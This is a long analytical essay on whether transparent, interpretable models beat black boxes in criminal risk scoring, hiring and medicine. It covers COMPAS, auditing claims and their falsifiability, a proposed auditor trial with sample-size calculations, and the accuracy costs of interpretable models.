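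Some scores look wrong. Rudin and colleagues found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including battery on a police officer, who had the lowest possible score for violence. According to the guide, only the two age variables can lower a score, so the researchers suspect that someone entered his record incorrectly or left it out. They can't confirm this without the formula and his form.

Publishing a formula doesn't prevent such errors. Rudin and colleagues also describe a Californian case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system. The court released him before trial, and he killed a bystander. A readable score makes such a mistake easy to find, but only if someone checks the form in time. Defendants have a strong motive to check for errors that raise their scores, but none to report errors that lower them.

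### Features that stand in for race

The COMPAS questionnaire has no question about race. Tim Brennan, one of the creators of COMPAS, told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that can be correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out makes the score less accurate. Someone who reads a published formula that omits race could wrongly conclude that the model affects every racial group alike.

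Rudin and colleagues show this with the simplest model they could find, which predicts arrest for anyone aged 24 or under and no arrest for everyone else. Among people in Broward County who were not arrested again, this rule wrongly flags black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white ones. Among those who were arrested again, it wrongly predicts no arrest for white defendants about 10 points more often than for black ones. The rule treats people of the same age identically, so both differences come entirely from the ages of the two groups.

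Someone has to apply the rule to real defendants and record their race to find these gaps, because reading the rule would not reveal them. This supports an objection by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who wrote the commentary *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*. According to the rejoinder, she argued that bias from unrepresentative data may be as hard to detect in a simple model as in a black box, and that simple statistics had been enough to expose unfairness in other systems.

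A visible rule is more useful once someone has found a gap, because everyone can see what causes it. People can then debate whether courts should use age at all. One could call the rule fair because its error rates are equal within each age group, but Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that any policy aimed at young people would still fall more heavily on black defendants. Both sides of this disagreement about values can at least work from the same facts.

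### Readable models that owners keep secret

Northpointe says that every agency using its scores already has full access to the variables and the scoring process. However, the people being scored do not have that access. Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017) recounts how a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years for fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, basing the sentence partly on a COMPAS score. He challenged the use of the score, but the state's Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016, emphasising that the score was only advisory and that judges could disregard it. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, pointed out that the judge had no better idea than the defence of how the score was calculated, a comment that Rudin and colleagues endorse.

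An interpretable model can still be secret, because its owner decides whether to disclose it. COMPAS is apparently both simple and secret. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) gives a reason for owners to keep such models secret ("transparent" here means open to outsiders). A lender's model is valuable because competitors don't have it, but they can copy it by submitting invented applications and studying the answers. True explanations make copying easier because each one reveals how the model treats a whole group of applicants. Zhong and colleagues worry that lenders will therefore avoid interpretable models and keep using black boxes with unfaithful explanations.

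Zhong and colleagues propose giving explanations that are true but as narrow as possible. Suppose that a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. It could tell a rejected 19-year-old that it refuses people aged 20 or younger with incomes below $5,000. Zhong and colleagues count this as faithful because the lender could have split its rule into one for people up to 20 and one for everyone older without changing any decision. In tests on three sets of credit data, no explanation of this kind covered anyone whom the model would have accepted, whereas LIME's explanations covered up to 20 per cent of such people. In some tests, attackers did about as badly with these narrow explanations as with none.

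A journalist or regulator who tries to work out the rule from outside would do just as badly. The 19-year-old may also think that age counted against them and that they should reapply at 21, which would not help. Zhong and colleagues list ways applicants could use these explanations, such as checking their data, appealing, or improving their situation. The explanation helps applicants check their data, since they can see whether the lender has the right income, but it is a poor guide to improving their situation.

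The proposal also departs from Rudin's earlier position. In her 2018 paper, she suggested paying the creators of readable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public. That may suit the courts, which spend public money and can use models that academics build for free. A private lender could lose more by publishing its model. But if the lender keeps the model secret, it is still a black box to the applicant by the definition in Rudin's 2018 paper.

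Outsiders can't follow a complex model even when it is published. In *Challenges for Transparency*, Weller (2017) mentions a Bulgarian law that requires much government software to be open source, and notes that people may learn little from code without the data.

Even so, Rodríguez could have contested the error with a published neural network. His lawyer could have run it once with the wrong entry and once with the right one, and compared the scores. Contesting an error in the data requires access to the model, but not the ability to read it. Readability matters when someone objects to the rule itself, for example because it counts arrests that never led to a conviction. A large part of the accountability argument therefore supports disclosure, and a black box that anyone can run would satisfy that part better than a simple model that nobody outside the company can see.

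### Whether people are owed reasons

Paul Zilly first heard about his COMPAS risk score at his sentencing hearing in 2013. He had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools, and his lawyer had agreed to a plea deal after the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. According to Angwin and colleagues, the judge said the risk assessment was "about as bad as it could be", overturned the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison.

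On one view, Zilly has a complaint even if the score was accurate, because officials who take away someone's liberty owe that person a reason he can examine and answer. Rudin and colleagues come close to this view when they call transparency a type of procedural fairness in its own right. However, their argument is still partly about mistakes, since they object to life-changing decisions by an "error-prone system" without a verifiable explanation. The view itself doesn't depend on mistakes, so a study showing that explanations don't improve decisions gives no reason to reject it.

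Someone who thinks courts owe defendants reasons, whatever the effect on accuracy, must accept that if readable models are less accurate, some people will go to prison or be victims of crime because a court used one. Weller raises a similar trade-off by asking whether people would prefer self-driving cars that are fully transparent and kill many people each year, or less transparent ones that kill far fewer. Courts won't have to choose between giving reasons and being accurate if, as Rudin argues, readable models predict re-arrest as well as black boxes do.

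The main reply is that a reason nobody can use is empty. Weller cites a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue for a library copying machine. 60 per cent of people let them in when they gave no reason, 94 per cent when they said they were in a rush, and 93 per cent when they said "because I have to make copies", which added no information. Weller worries that companies could use empty explanations to soothe people in the same way. The people in the queue were giving up only a few minutes, so the result may not apply to someone facing prison. But it is a good reason not to treat satisfaction with an explanation as evidence that the explanation was worth having.

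Defenders of the view can accept much of this and still say that people are owed reasons they can check, either themselves or with the help of a lawyer or a newspaper. A formula that lets a prisoner recalculate his score meets this condition even if most prisoners never try, while a vague statement that the model considered his criminal history does not. But this defence makes usefulness part of what people are owed, and researchers can measure it. They could give defence lawyers a formula and some completed forms, plant errors in a few, and count how many the lawyers find and successfully challenge. The experiments on apartments, students and houses did not test anything like this.

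### An experiment with job seekers

Whether people want such procedures for their own sake is a separate, empirical question. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested this with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by.

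The researchers randomly varied six features of each system. Two were the error rate (10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants wrongly rejected) and whether the AI decided alone or a human made the final decision. The other four were a "meaningful explanation", the option of human evaluation from the start, human review after a rejection, and an independent bias audit. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a system, averaged over the other features.

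If people value an appeal only because it corrects errors, they should value it more when there are more errors to correct. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how much each feature's effect changed as the error rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent. Before looking at the data, they registered 5 percentage points in either direction as the largest change they would consider negligible, and used equivalence tests to check whether the changes were smaller.

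| Feature | Effect on being chosen (percentage points) | Change in effect as errors rise (90% interval) | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | +27.2 | −4.6 (−6.7 to −2.5) | No |
| Appeal | +15.6 | +0.1 (−2.0 to +2.2) | Yes |
| Human option from the start | +12.9 | +0.5 (−1.6 to +2.6) | Yes |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 (−1.1 to +3.0) | Yes |
| Bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 (−0.9 to +3.2) | Yes |

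Cutting the error rate from 30 to 10 per cent made people 28.5 points more likely to choose a system, about the same effect as involving a human. Explanation was not one of the four features in the registered hypotheses, so the researchers analysed it separately. Human involvement failed the equivalence test because people seemed to value it less at the highest error rate, whereas they would be expected to value it more if they wanted humans to correct errors. This drop was not significant in an alternative statistical model.

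The margin is wide relative to the effects of the weaker features. The audit added 6.6 points at the lowest error rate, so its effect could have grown by three quarters and still counted as unchanged. With a margin of 3 points, the appeal and the human option still count as unchanged, while explanation and the audit narrowly fail to qualify. But a simple error-correction account predicts changes much larger than either margin. If the value of an appeal were proportional to the number of wrongful rejections, it would triple from 15 points to about 45, and the interval excludes any value close to that.

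The results therefore count against the idea that job seekers want appeals only to fix mistakes, but they don't show why job seekers want appeals. Wang and colleagues suggest that applicants may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many errors, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. Participants may also have counted the attractive features in each column without considering how they work together. They were paid £0.84 on average, at about £10.22 an hour, which implies that they spent around five minutes on the whole survey.

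Participants were also choosing between imaginary employers. They could not reject both systems, and the features required nothing of them, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. How much people want a procedure may not reflect how much it helps them. Participants gave the bias audit the least weight, for example, although an audit might prevent more wrongful rejections than an appeal that few people use. Preferences also can't settle what employers owe applicants, since people can be owed something they don't ask for.

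The experiment provides even less evidence about transparent models in particular. It did not compare a readable model with a black box accompanied by a post hoc explanation. Participants saw a promise of a "meaningful explanation" but never saw the explanation itself, so none of them had to read a rule and decide whether it was useful.

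## Is the auditing argument unfalsifiable?

Advocates promoted transparent models partly as a way to help judges and doctors notice a model's mistakes. Researchers tested this on users and mostly failed to find the benefit. Defenders then pointed to auditors, validators and the public, whom those researchers had not studied. If a study of auditors also finds no benefit, defenders could point to auditors with more experience or more time, and some group will always remain untested. Meanwhile, every success story, such as the asthma curve, counts in favour of transparency. A critic can therefore object that no result would persuade defenders to give up the claim, so their confidence in it can't come from evidence.

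A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it is false. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, similarly argue that researchers studying deep neural networks too often rely on displays that feel convincing and never state what would prove them wrong. One example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. When researchers randomized all of a network's parameters, many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before. The maps looked sensible because they traced the edges of objects, which people also notice.

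Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues drew the same lesson from their apartment experiments and called for "user testing over intuition". But they also wrote that data scientists or domain experts might produce different results. So both the researchers who found the null result and people defending transparency against it have suggested that untested readers might benefit.

### Untested, untestable and protected claims

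The objection can mean that nobody has tested the auditing claim, that nobody could test it in practice, or that its defenders would not accept any test.

The claim is largely untested. In the closest study, 11 data scientists looked for planted faults, but none worked without an interpretability tool. Untested claims are common in this field. For *Position*, a paper calling for clearer foundations in explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Only 11 per cent included a user study, while 77 per cent proposed a new method. Of 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, about half had used explanations for debugging, but only four had evaluated them with a user study.

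It is harder to argue that nobody could test the claim. Real faults are often unknown, but researchers can plant faults and count how many of them people find. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two tests of this kind from 2016, before the apartment experiments. In one, people saw explanations from a model with a known bug, and the researchers checked whether they identified its faulty reasoning. In the other, people chose between two models with similar validation performance, only one of which had a bug. Professionals can take part in controlled experiments too. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a blinded, randomised experiment that measured analysts' accuracy, confidence and time, with and without explanations.

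Whether the auditing argument is unfalsifiable depends on its wording. Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a vague hypothesis, using the example of neurons that respond to a single feature, and the same steps work for auditing.

| Strength | Claim about neurons | Comparable claim about auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Neurons that respond to one feature are the foundation of how networks work | Transparency is the foundation of trustworthy models |
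| Weak | If such neurons matter, researchers should find some | If transparency helps auditors, someone should find a fault by reading a model |
| Average | Disabling these neurons should lower accuracy | Auditors who can read a model should find more planted faults than auditors who can't |
| Strong | Disabling neurons for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, but disabling combinations of neurons should do more damage if networks rely on those instead | Specialists who can read a model should find at least 10 percentage points more faults than specialists with a black box and good tools, in the same time and without more false alarms |

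The weak claim about auditing is already known to be true, because the researchers in the apartment study read their own formula and saw that it overvalued bathrooms. One example establishes the claim, and no number of failed audits could refute it. But it is a poor basis for policy, because a hospital needs to know how often auditors find faults and whether another method would find as many. The objection that the argument is unfalsifiable is fair when defenders make only the weak claim, but it doesn't apply to the strong one.

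### When it is fair to narrow a claim

People often narrow a claim after it fails, and they can have good reasons to. Suppose a company says its drug prevents migraines, and a large trial finds no benefit. The company then says the drug works for people whose migraines began before age 20. If the company wrote this claim in its plans before the trial, it can't have come up with the claim in response to the failure. If the company thought of the claim only afterwards, the claim may still be true, but the company should run a new trial on such people and accept the result.

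The same rule applies to claims about transparency. Narrowing a claim is legitimate if its defenders made the narrower claim before the failure, or if the narrower claim predicts something that nobody has yet observed. It is evasion if the narrower claim only fits known results and its defenders don't say what else they expect. Making the narrower claim early shows only that the failure didn't prompt it, so defenders still need evidence that it is true.

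Defenders should also narrow their recommendations. If transparency helps only auditors, hospitals have a reason to hire auditors and give them time to read models, but not to put coefficients on a doctor's screen or assume that a doctor who can see the formula will catch its mistakes. A defender who cites the benefit to auditors when challenged, but still promises that doctors will catch mistakes, has not really narrowed the claim.

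### What advocates said before the experiments

The arguments from auditing and accountability predate the null results, so defenders did not invent them to escape those results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues first posted their study in February 2018. Caruana and colleagues published the pneumonia curves in 2015 and argued then that experts could find and repair faults by reading them. Secrecy was a central complaint about COMPAS in 2016, and in 2017 Caruana described the decision to keep neural networks away from pneumonia patients.

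Rudin's paper appeared later in 2018, although it drew on her older work with power engineers in New York. In it, she claimed benefits both for the people who check models and for the judges who use them, and she and her colleagues repeated the promise to users in 2021. The critic is therefore wrong about the order of events but right that advocates promised users a benefit. Those who now say that transparency was always meant for auditors omit Rudin's claim that it would also help users.

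Some arguments were made after the experiments. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that a developer who attaches an explanation model to a black box has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. The apartment results are not evidence for or against this argument, but it leads to a new prediction that people with a black box and explanations should take longer to find the same faults than people with an interpretable model. This is a legitimate claim by the rule above, and researchers could test it by timing both groups.

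The rule also applies to the finding that the 11 data scientists found only a quarter of the planted data faults. Defenders could reply that specialists in the subject would have done better. That reply is legitimate if defenders expect specialists to find more faults in a similar exercise and would count it against transparency if the specialists didn't.

### Properties that need no user study

One reply to the objection is that some claims about transparent models are not about users. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about interpretability by how someone could refute them. Researchers can determine mathematically whether a model satisfies a stated condition, and they can use benchmarks to test whether models of a certain form can do a task. But they have to test people to find out whether a person can correctly predict a model's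 behaviour.

The distinction is sound. Checking that a GAM's prediction is the sum of its curves doesn't require a user study. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also tested a formal claim without one, by comparing KernelSHAP's feature rankings with the exact rankings. The correlation, which doesn't depend on whether people understand the rankings, rose from 0.72 with 25 samples to 0.87 with 500.

However, a formal property matters to an auditor only if people can use it. Barbiero and colleagues start from three conditions that make a model interpretable to a person with limited time. Each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it does for the person, the prediction must depend only on those concepts, and the model must combine them in ways the person can reason about. The first and last conditions depend on facts about people.

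The heart-rate feature in the pneumonia model does not meet the condition about meaning. Its curve showed exactly how the model used the feature, but a value of zero apparently stood for a normal heart rate, and a doctor would read it as no pulse.

The condition about reasoning depends on how much people can handle. Barbiero and colleagues note that nobody could meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions. We can't determine mathematically where the limit lies between a four-line rule list and a rule of that length. In the apartment experiments, people already struggled to simulate a model with eight visible coefficients.

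The theory also gives little support to the simple models that Rudin recommends. In Barbiero and colleagues' comparison of methods, linear models and decision trees meet none of the three conditions, because using them means assuming that their inputs mean what people think they mean. That assumption is often reasonable for a column of ages, but someone still has to check it.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a falsifiable claim about debugging needs a stable component that causes the behaviour, predictable effects when someone changes that component, and clear criteria for success or failure. They also argue that many interpretations of neural networks fall short. A GAM easily meets the first two requirements, because deleting its asthma curve changes every prediction by a known amount. It doesn't provide a criterion for success,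 so a hospital has to decide what would count as a better model for its patients and then find out whether the edit produced one.

### Moral claims

Another reply is that some arguments for transparency are moral rather than predictive. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept one such argument. They write that policy makers may demand transparency in models used in court, to be sure that decisions don't depend on race or proxies for race. An experiment on apartment prices can't show that policy makers are wrong to want this.

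But the assurance is worth having only if people who read a model can tell whether it contains a proxy for race. The rule based only on age left out race and still wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. Researchers could give policy makers several formulas, some with strong proxies for race, and ask which ones they would approve. If policy makers could not identify the formulas with strong proxies, reading them would give false assurance.

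The view that courts owe defendants reasons they can check also depends on whether defendants or their lawyers are able to check them. Someone might avoid this dependence by taking the stricter moral view that a state must publish any rule it uses to punish people, even if nobody reads it. No experiment could refute that view, but this is not a defect, because people don't normally test moral principles by experiment. However, the principle gives no reason to expect that auditors will find more faults, so defenders can't use it as evidence that transparency makes models safer. It also requires the state to publish its rule, but not to choose a simple one.

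### A trial of auditors

The auditing claim needs a test in which some auditors read a transparent model while others examine a black box by other means. It could work like this:

1. The researchers take a set of patient records and keep an untouched copy. In a working copy they plant a fault, for example by changing some deaths to survivals among patients with one condition, as if those patients had received better care.
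2. They split the working copy into training records and held-out records, so that the fault is in both. They then train a transparent model and a black box, and check that the two are about equally accurate and have learned the fault to a similar degree. They also train some models on untouched records, so that not every model has a planted fault.
3. They assign specialists at random to one kind of model. All of them receive the same held-out records, the same description of what the model is for and the same amount of time. Nobody tells them how many faults to expect or of what kind.
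4. The specialists list the faults they find, with the most serious first, and repair what they can.
5. A program scores the lists by rules that the researchers fixed in advance.

Planting the fault in the records recreates the asthma problem. If the researchers changed only the model, auditors could find the fault by comparing the model's predictions with the held-out outcomes, and the trial would not test whether reading the model helps auditors find faults that this comparison would miss.

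The black-box group needs good tools, or the trial will unfairly favour transparency. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at least be able to query a model freely, so this group should have that access. It should also have explanation methods, because auditors who see only predictions would have much less to work with. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measured how much explanations convey by turning them into predictors. A predictor built from SHAP explanations of a black box had an AUC of 0.895, almost the same as the 0.900 of a GAM trained directly on the outcomes.

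Both groups should also have AI tools. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), AI auditors with a calculation tool examined simulated clinical networks equally well whether or not they could see the weights. Their success depended on being able to run many automated tests. If only one group could do this, the trial would mainly measure the value of the AI.

The researchers should plant several kinds of fault, because the best method may depend on what the auditor is looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as auditors. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals for estimating how differently a model treated two groups. Access to internals mattered most for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer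 to another input. In the audit exercises on language models in *How to train your model organism* (2026), tools that examined a model's internals helped an AI auditor recover planted racial biases, but one of those tools made it worse at recovering age biases.

A third group could receive the transparent model with its curves hidden. If this group did as well as the group that saw the curves, any advantage over the black-box group would probably come from the model's simpler behaviour, which makes it easier to test from outside, rather than from reading the model.

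### What to measure

The main outcome is the share of planted faults that auditors find. False alarms matter too, because someone has to investigate each one. Liu and Yang tested an AI auditor that reported an average of 1.5 problems per audit for logistic regressions, 4.1 for neural networks and 22.5 for a type of GAM whose curves are made of small steps. The AI queried the models and did not read their curves, so people might behave differently, but the many small steps could also give human readers many odd shapes to worry about. The order of the reported problems also matters. In 68 of the 69 audits in which the AI found the planted flaw, it listed that flaw first, so someone who checked only the first item would usually have found it.

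Researchers should test their scoring rules on a few audits before the trial. Liu and Yang expected at most a tenth of the AI's reports to fail their check, but far more did, mainly because the check tested for large average effects and the AI also reported small local ones. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes another inexpensive way to prepare, by replacing the human participant with an algorithm that tries to detect a data bug from the explanations. If the algorithm fails, the display may not contain enough information for a person to succeed.

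The trial should also record how long auditors take and how well their repaired models perform. In the pneumonia case, there were no untouched records to show whether deleting the asthma effect was the right repair. In the trial, researchers can run each repaired model on the untouched records and measure its error for the patients affected by the planted fault. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, since a fault that affects few patients barely changes it.

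Auditors' satisfaction should not count as success. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave people chess puzzles with recommended moves. One group received useful explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". A second group was told only that the move was "the most advantageous", which they already knew, and a third received no explanation. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that most explanations, whatever their quality, make people more satisfied.

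### How many auditors the trial needs

Suppose that each auditor examines one model with one planted fault, and that 40 per cent of the black-box group find it. The researchers want 80 per cent power to detect a rise to 60 per cent in the transparent group. The number of auditors needed in each group is:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx 97$$

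Here $p_1$ is 0.4, $p_2$ is 0.6 and $\bar{p}$ is their average, 0.5. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 is for 80 per cent power. The starting rate makes little difference, since detecting an equally large rise from 25 to 45 per cent takes about 89 auditors per group. The size of the rise matters much more, and detecting a rise from 40 to 50 per cent takes about 390 per group.

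Auditors can examine more than one model, but their results won't be independent, because someone who finds one fault is more likely to find others. Liu and Yang use a standard correction for this. If each auditor examines $m$ models and the correlation between results from the same auditor is $\rho$, each auditor counts as this many independent results:

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If each auditor checks six models and the correlation between an auditor's results is 0.2, the six results count as three independent ones, so 33 auditors per group would be enough to detect the rise to 60 per cent. If the correlation were 1, the extra models would add nothing. Repeat audits added nothing for Liu and Yang's AI, which gave the same result in all three audits of each flawed model, so its 72 audits counted as only 24. The researchers should also use many different faults, to avoid the problem with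 the apartment experiments, where the evidence of harm came from only three apartments.

A trial that could count against transparency has to be larger. If each group had 97 auditors with one fault each, and both groups found the same share, the 95 per cent interval would be about plus or minus 14 percentage points. That would exclude a 20-point advantage for readers but not a 10-point one, which a hospital might well think worth having. To have an 80 per cent chance of excluding a 10-point advantage when there is none, the researchers need about 300 independent results per group. They could get the equivalent from 100 auditors per group, each examining six models, if the correlation between an auditor's results is again 0.2. At an hour per model, this would take about 1,200 hours of specialists' time.

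### Results that would count against transparency

Before the trial begins, advocates and critics should agree on what each result would mean. If the margin is 10 percentage points, they could agree on the following.

| Result | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| Readers have no advantage, and the interval excludes one of 10 points | The claim that reading a model reveals faults that other methods miss |
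| Readers find more faults but also raise many more false alarms | The claim that reading makes audits more efficient |
| Readers find more faults, but their repaired models do no better on the untouched records | The claim that auditors can turn what they read into safer models |
| Readers do no better than auditors who have the same model with its curves hidden | The claim that reading, and not just simplicity, is what helps |
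| Readers find fewer faults | The general case for giving auditors transparent models |

Defenders and critics should also agree in advance on who counts as a qualified auditor. Otherwise, defenders could dismiss a bad result by saying that the auditors lacked experience, and critics could dismiss a good one by saying that the black-box group had poor tools. Such an agreement seems possible, because Rudin and Wortman Vaughan, one of the apartment researchers, co-wrote *Position*, whose checklist for explainability papers includes the question of whether any experiment could refute the main claim. But Moshkovitz and colleagues aim that checklist mainly at post hoc explanations. They cite Rudin in saying that interpretable models are preferable where feasible, and do not ask whether an experiment could refute that preference.

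A bad result would apply only to models and auditors like those in the trial. If hospital specialists gained nothing from reading a GAM with 46 features, an advocate could still say they would gain from a four-line rule list. That reply would be legitimate by the rule for narrowing claims if the advocate had said so before the trial, or was willing to repeat it with rule lists and accept the result.

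## Accuracy costs and the burden of proof

Nobody has run a trial like this, so a hospital choosing a model today doesn't know how much its auditors would gain from reading it. How much that matters depends on accuracy. If a transparent model and a black box are equally accurate, even a small chance that an auditor will find a fault is enough to favour the transparent model. The null results remove one reason for choosing it, but they don't support choosing the black box. If the transparent model makes one more error per hundred patients, however, the hospital accepts a measured harm in return for a benefit that user studies have mostly failed to find.

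Grote and Buchholz write in *Shaking up the dogma* that, if the user studies are taken at face value, "there is little point in trading off accuracy ...". This follows only if transparency has no other benefits, such as better audits, and it does not apply where choosing an interpretable model doesn't reduce accuracy.

### What AUC measures

Most model comparisons report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A model scores each case, and its user flags every case above some threshold. To draw the curve, researchers try every threshold and plot the share of true cases flagged against the share of other cases flagged. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen other case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

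If one model has an AUC of 0.917 and another 0.900, the better model correctly ranks about 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of one person with the outcome and one without. This doesn't mean that 17 more people in 1,000 get the right decision, because an error rate also depends on the decision threshold and on how common the outcome is. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged.

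The study of heart attacks by Bin Tareaf and colleagues shows that AUC and overall error rate can rank two models in opposite order. Their transparent model had an AUC of 0.843. With its threshold set to catch about 85 per cent of the people who had had a heart attack, it wrongly flagged 32 per cent of everyone else. Only 5.7 per cent of the people in the study had had a heart attack, so the model was wrong about roughly 31 per cent of people overall. A rule that predicts "no heart attack" for everyone has an AUC of only 0.5 but is wrong about just 5.7 per cent of people.

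A given difference in AUC therefore does not correspond to a fixed difference in error rate. Suppose that the scores of true cases and other cases follow bell curves of equal width, and that the user picks the threshold with the fewest errors. If half of all cases are true cases, the model with an AUC of 0.900 has an error rate about 1.9 percentage points higher than the one with 0.917. If 5 per cent are true cases, its error rate is only about 0.24 points higher.

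### Evidence from tabular data

Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models on survey answers from 442,067 Americans. The only transparent model was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees and adds terms for some pairs of features. Its AUC of 0.8430 was 0.0010 below that of the best model, a neural network called TabICL. The researchers had set a margin of 0.005 in advance, and the EBM was no worse than any of the other nine models by more than that. It was equivalent to eight of them within the same margin, and the ninth may have been worse than the EBM by slightly more than the margin.

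The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of model. Removing two features that often follow from heart disease (a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest scan) lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. Without those features, the ten models' AUCs differed by at most 0.0045.

This is good evidence that transparency did not reduce accuracy on this problem. But even logistic regression came within 0.0035 of the best model, so these answers contained little that only a complex model could use. The data also came from one survey, in which people reported their own past heart attacks.

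The gap was larger in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, where black boxes had an AUC of 0.917, a GAM 0.900 and a linear model 0.883, averaged over eight datasets on subjects such as diabetes, spam and wine quality. The black-box figure is also an average over four kinds of model, so picking the best one for each dataset would probably widen the gap. The paper attributes the gap to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Its GAM had no terms for pairs of features, unlike the EBM in the heart study.

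Adding those terms can make a model harder to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces EBMs learn for pairs of features are often so irregular that nobody can meaningfully check them against what experts know. Koike's alternative limits each pair to a simple smooth bump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as a standard GAM and came close to GAMs with unrestricted pairs. An organisation therefore can't cite an EBM's accuracy as evidence that a model its auditors can read would be as accurate.

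Researchers at INSEAD, a business school, and the University of Antwerp compared much smaller transparent models, with at most seven rules, leaves or coefficients, with black boxes on 90 datasets. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) says that 70 per cent of the time, organisations could use a more explainable model without sacrificing accuracy, and INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* repeats the claim. In the study's detailed results, however, the best black box beat the best transparent model on 69 per cent of the datasets. Both figures could be right if the 70 per cent includes datasets where the transparent model was only slightly less accurate, since the gap was small on most datasets and very large on a few. The summaries don't explain this, so a reader would think that black boxes usually have no advantage at all.

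Broad rankings also favour black boxes. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods by Elo, the chess rating system, treating each dataset as a contest. A tuned EBM scored 1292 and the neural network RealMLP scored 1569, which implies the network would beat the EBM on about 83 per cent of datasets. Linear models scored 919. Elo counts wins but not their size, so it can't show how many more errors an EBM would make.

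Black boxes have also improved since then. *TabAbax* (2026) gives a newer ranking of 99 methods on 51 datasets, led by tabular foundation models, which train on many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new one without further training. One of these, TabPFN-3.5, scored 1859, while the older TabPFN-2.6 scored 1577. The heart study used a still older version, so its result may not hold against the best black boxes of late 2026. Even so, the gap on that problem would probably stay small, because logistic regression came so close to every other method.

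### A break-even condition

Whether an accuracy cost is worth paying depends on what transparency gives in return. An organisation should prefer the transparent model when

$$p \cdot g \cdot f + u > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model has a serious hidden fault, $g$ is the added chance that someone finds and repairs it because the model is transparent, and $f$ is the share of decisions that the fault would spoil. The term $u$ is the benefit to users, measured as a reduction in the error rate, and $c$ is the transparent model's added error rate.

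Suppose $p$ is 0.3, $f$ is 0.05, $u$ is zero and $c$ is 0.005. Over 10,000 decisions, the transparent model makes 50 extra errors. If $g$ is 0.4, it prevents 60 on average (10,000 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.05), so it is the better choice. If $g$ is 0.2, it prevents only 30, and the black box is better. The two models break even when $g$ is one third.

If $c$ is zero, any positive $g$ favours transparency, and a null result for users doesn't change that. If $c$ is 0.019, as in the example where half of all cases were true cases, the transparent model makes 190 extra errors. Auditors who found and repaired every fault would prevent only 150, so auditing alone can't justify the extra errors. Transparency would also have to benefit users, and the apartment experiments found no such benefit. Harm to users matters less, because an organisation can hide the coefficients from users and still show them to auditors.

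The condition treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. A fault that sends asthma patients home may kill them, while an ordinary error may only keep a healthy patient in hospital overnight. Multiplying $p \cdot g \cdot f$ by a weight $w$ allows for this difference. The weight is the number of ordinary errors that are as bad as one error caused by the fault. The table gives the smallest $g$ at which transparency breaks even, with $p$, $f$ and $u$ as before.

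| Added error rate | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0024 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.005 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 0.019 | Impossible | Impossible | 0.63 | 0.25 |

With $c$ at 0.005, doubling the weight makes transparency worthwhile when $g$ is 0.2, and halving it makes the black box better even when $g$ is 0.4. The lower weight could apply if, for example, the black box's extra accuracy caught cases of sepsis while the hidden fault only caused unnecessary blood tests.

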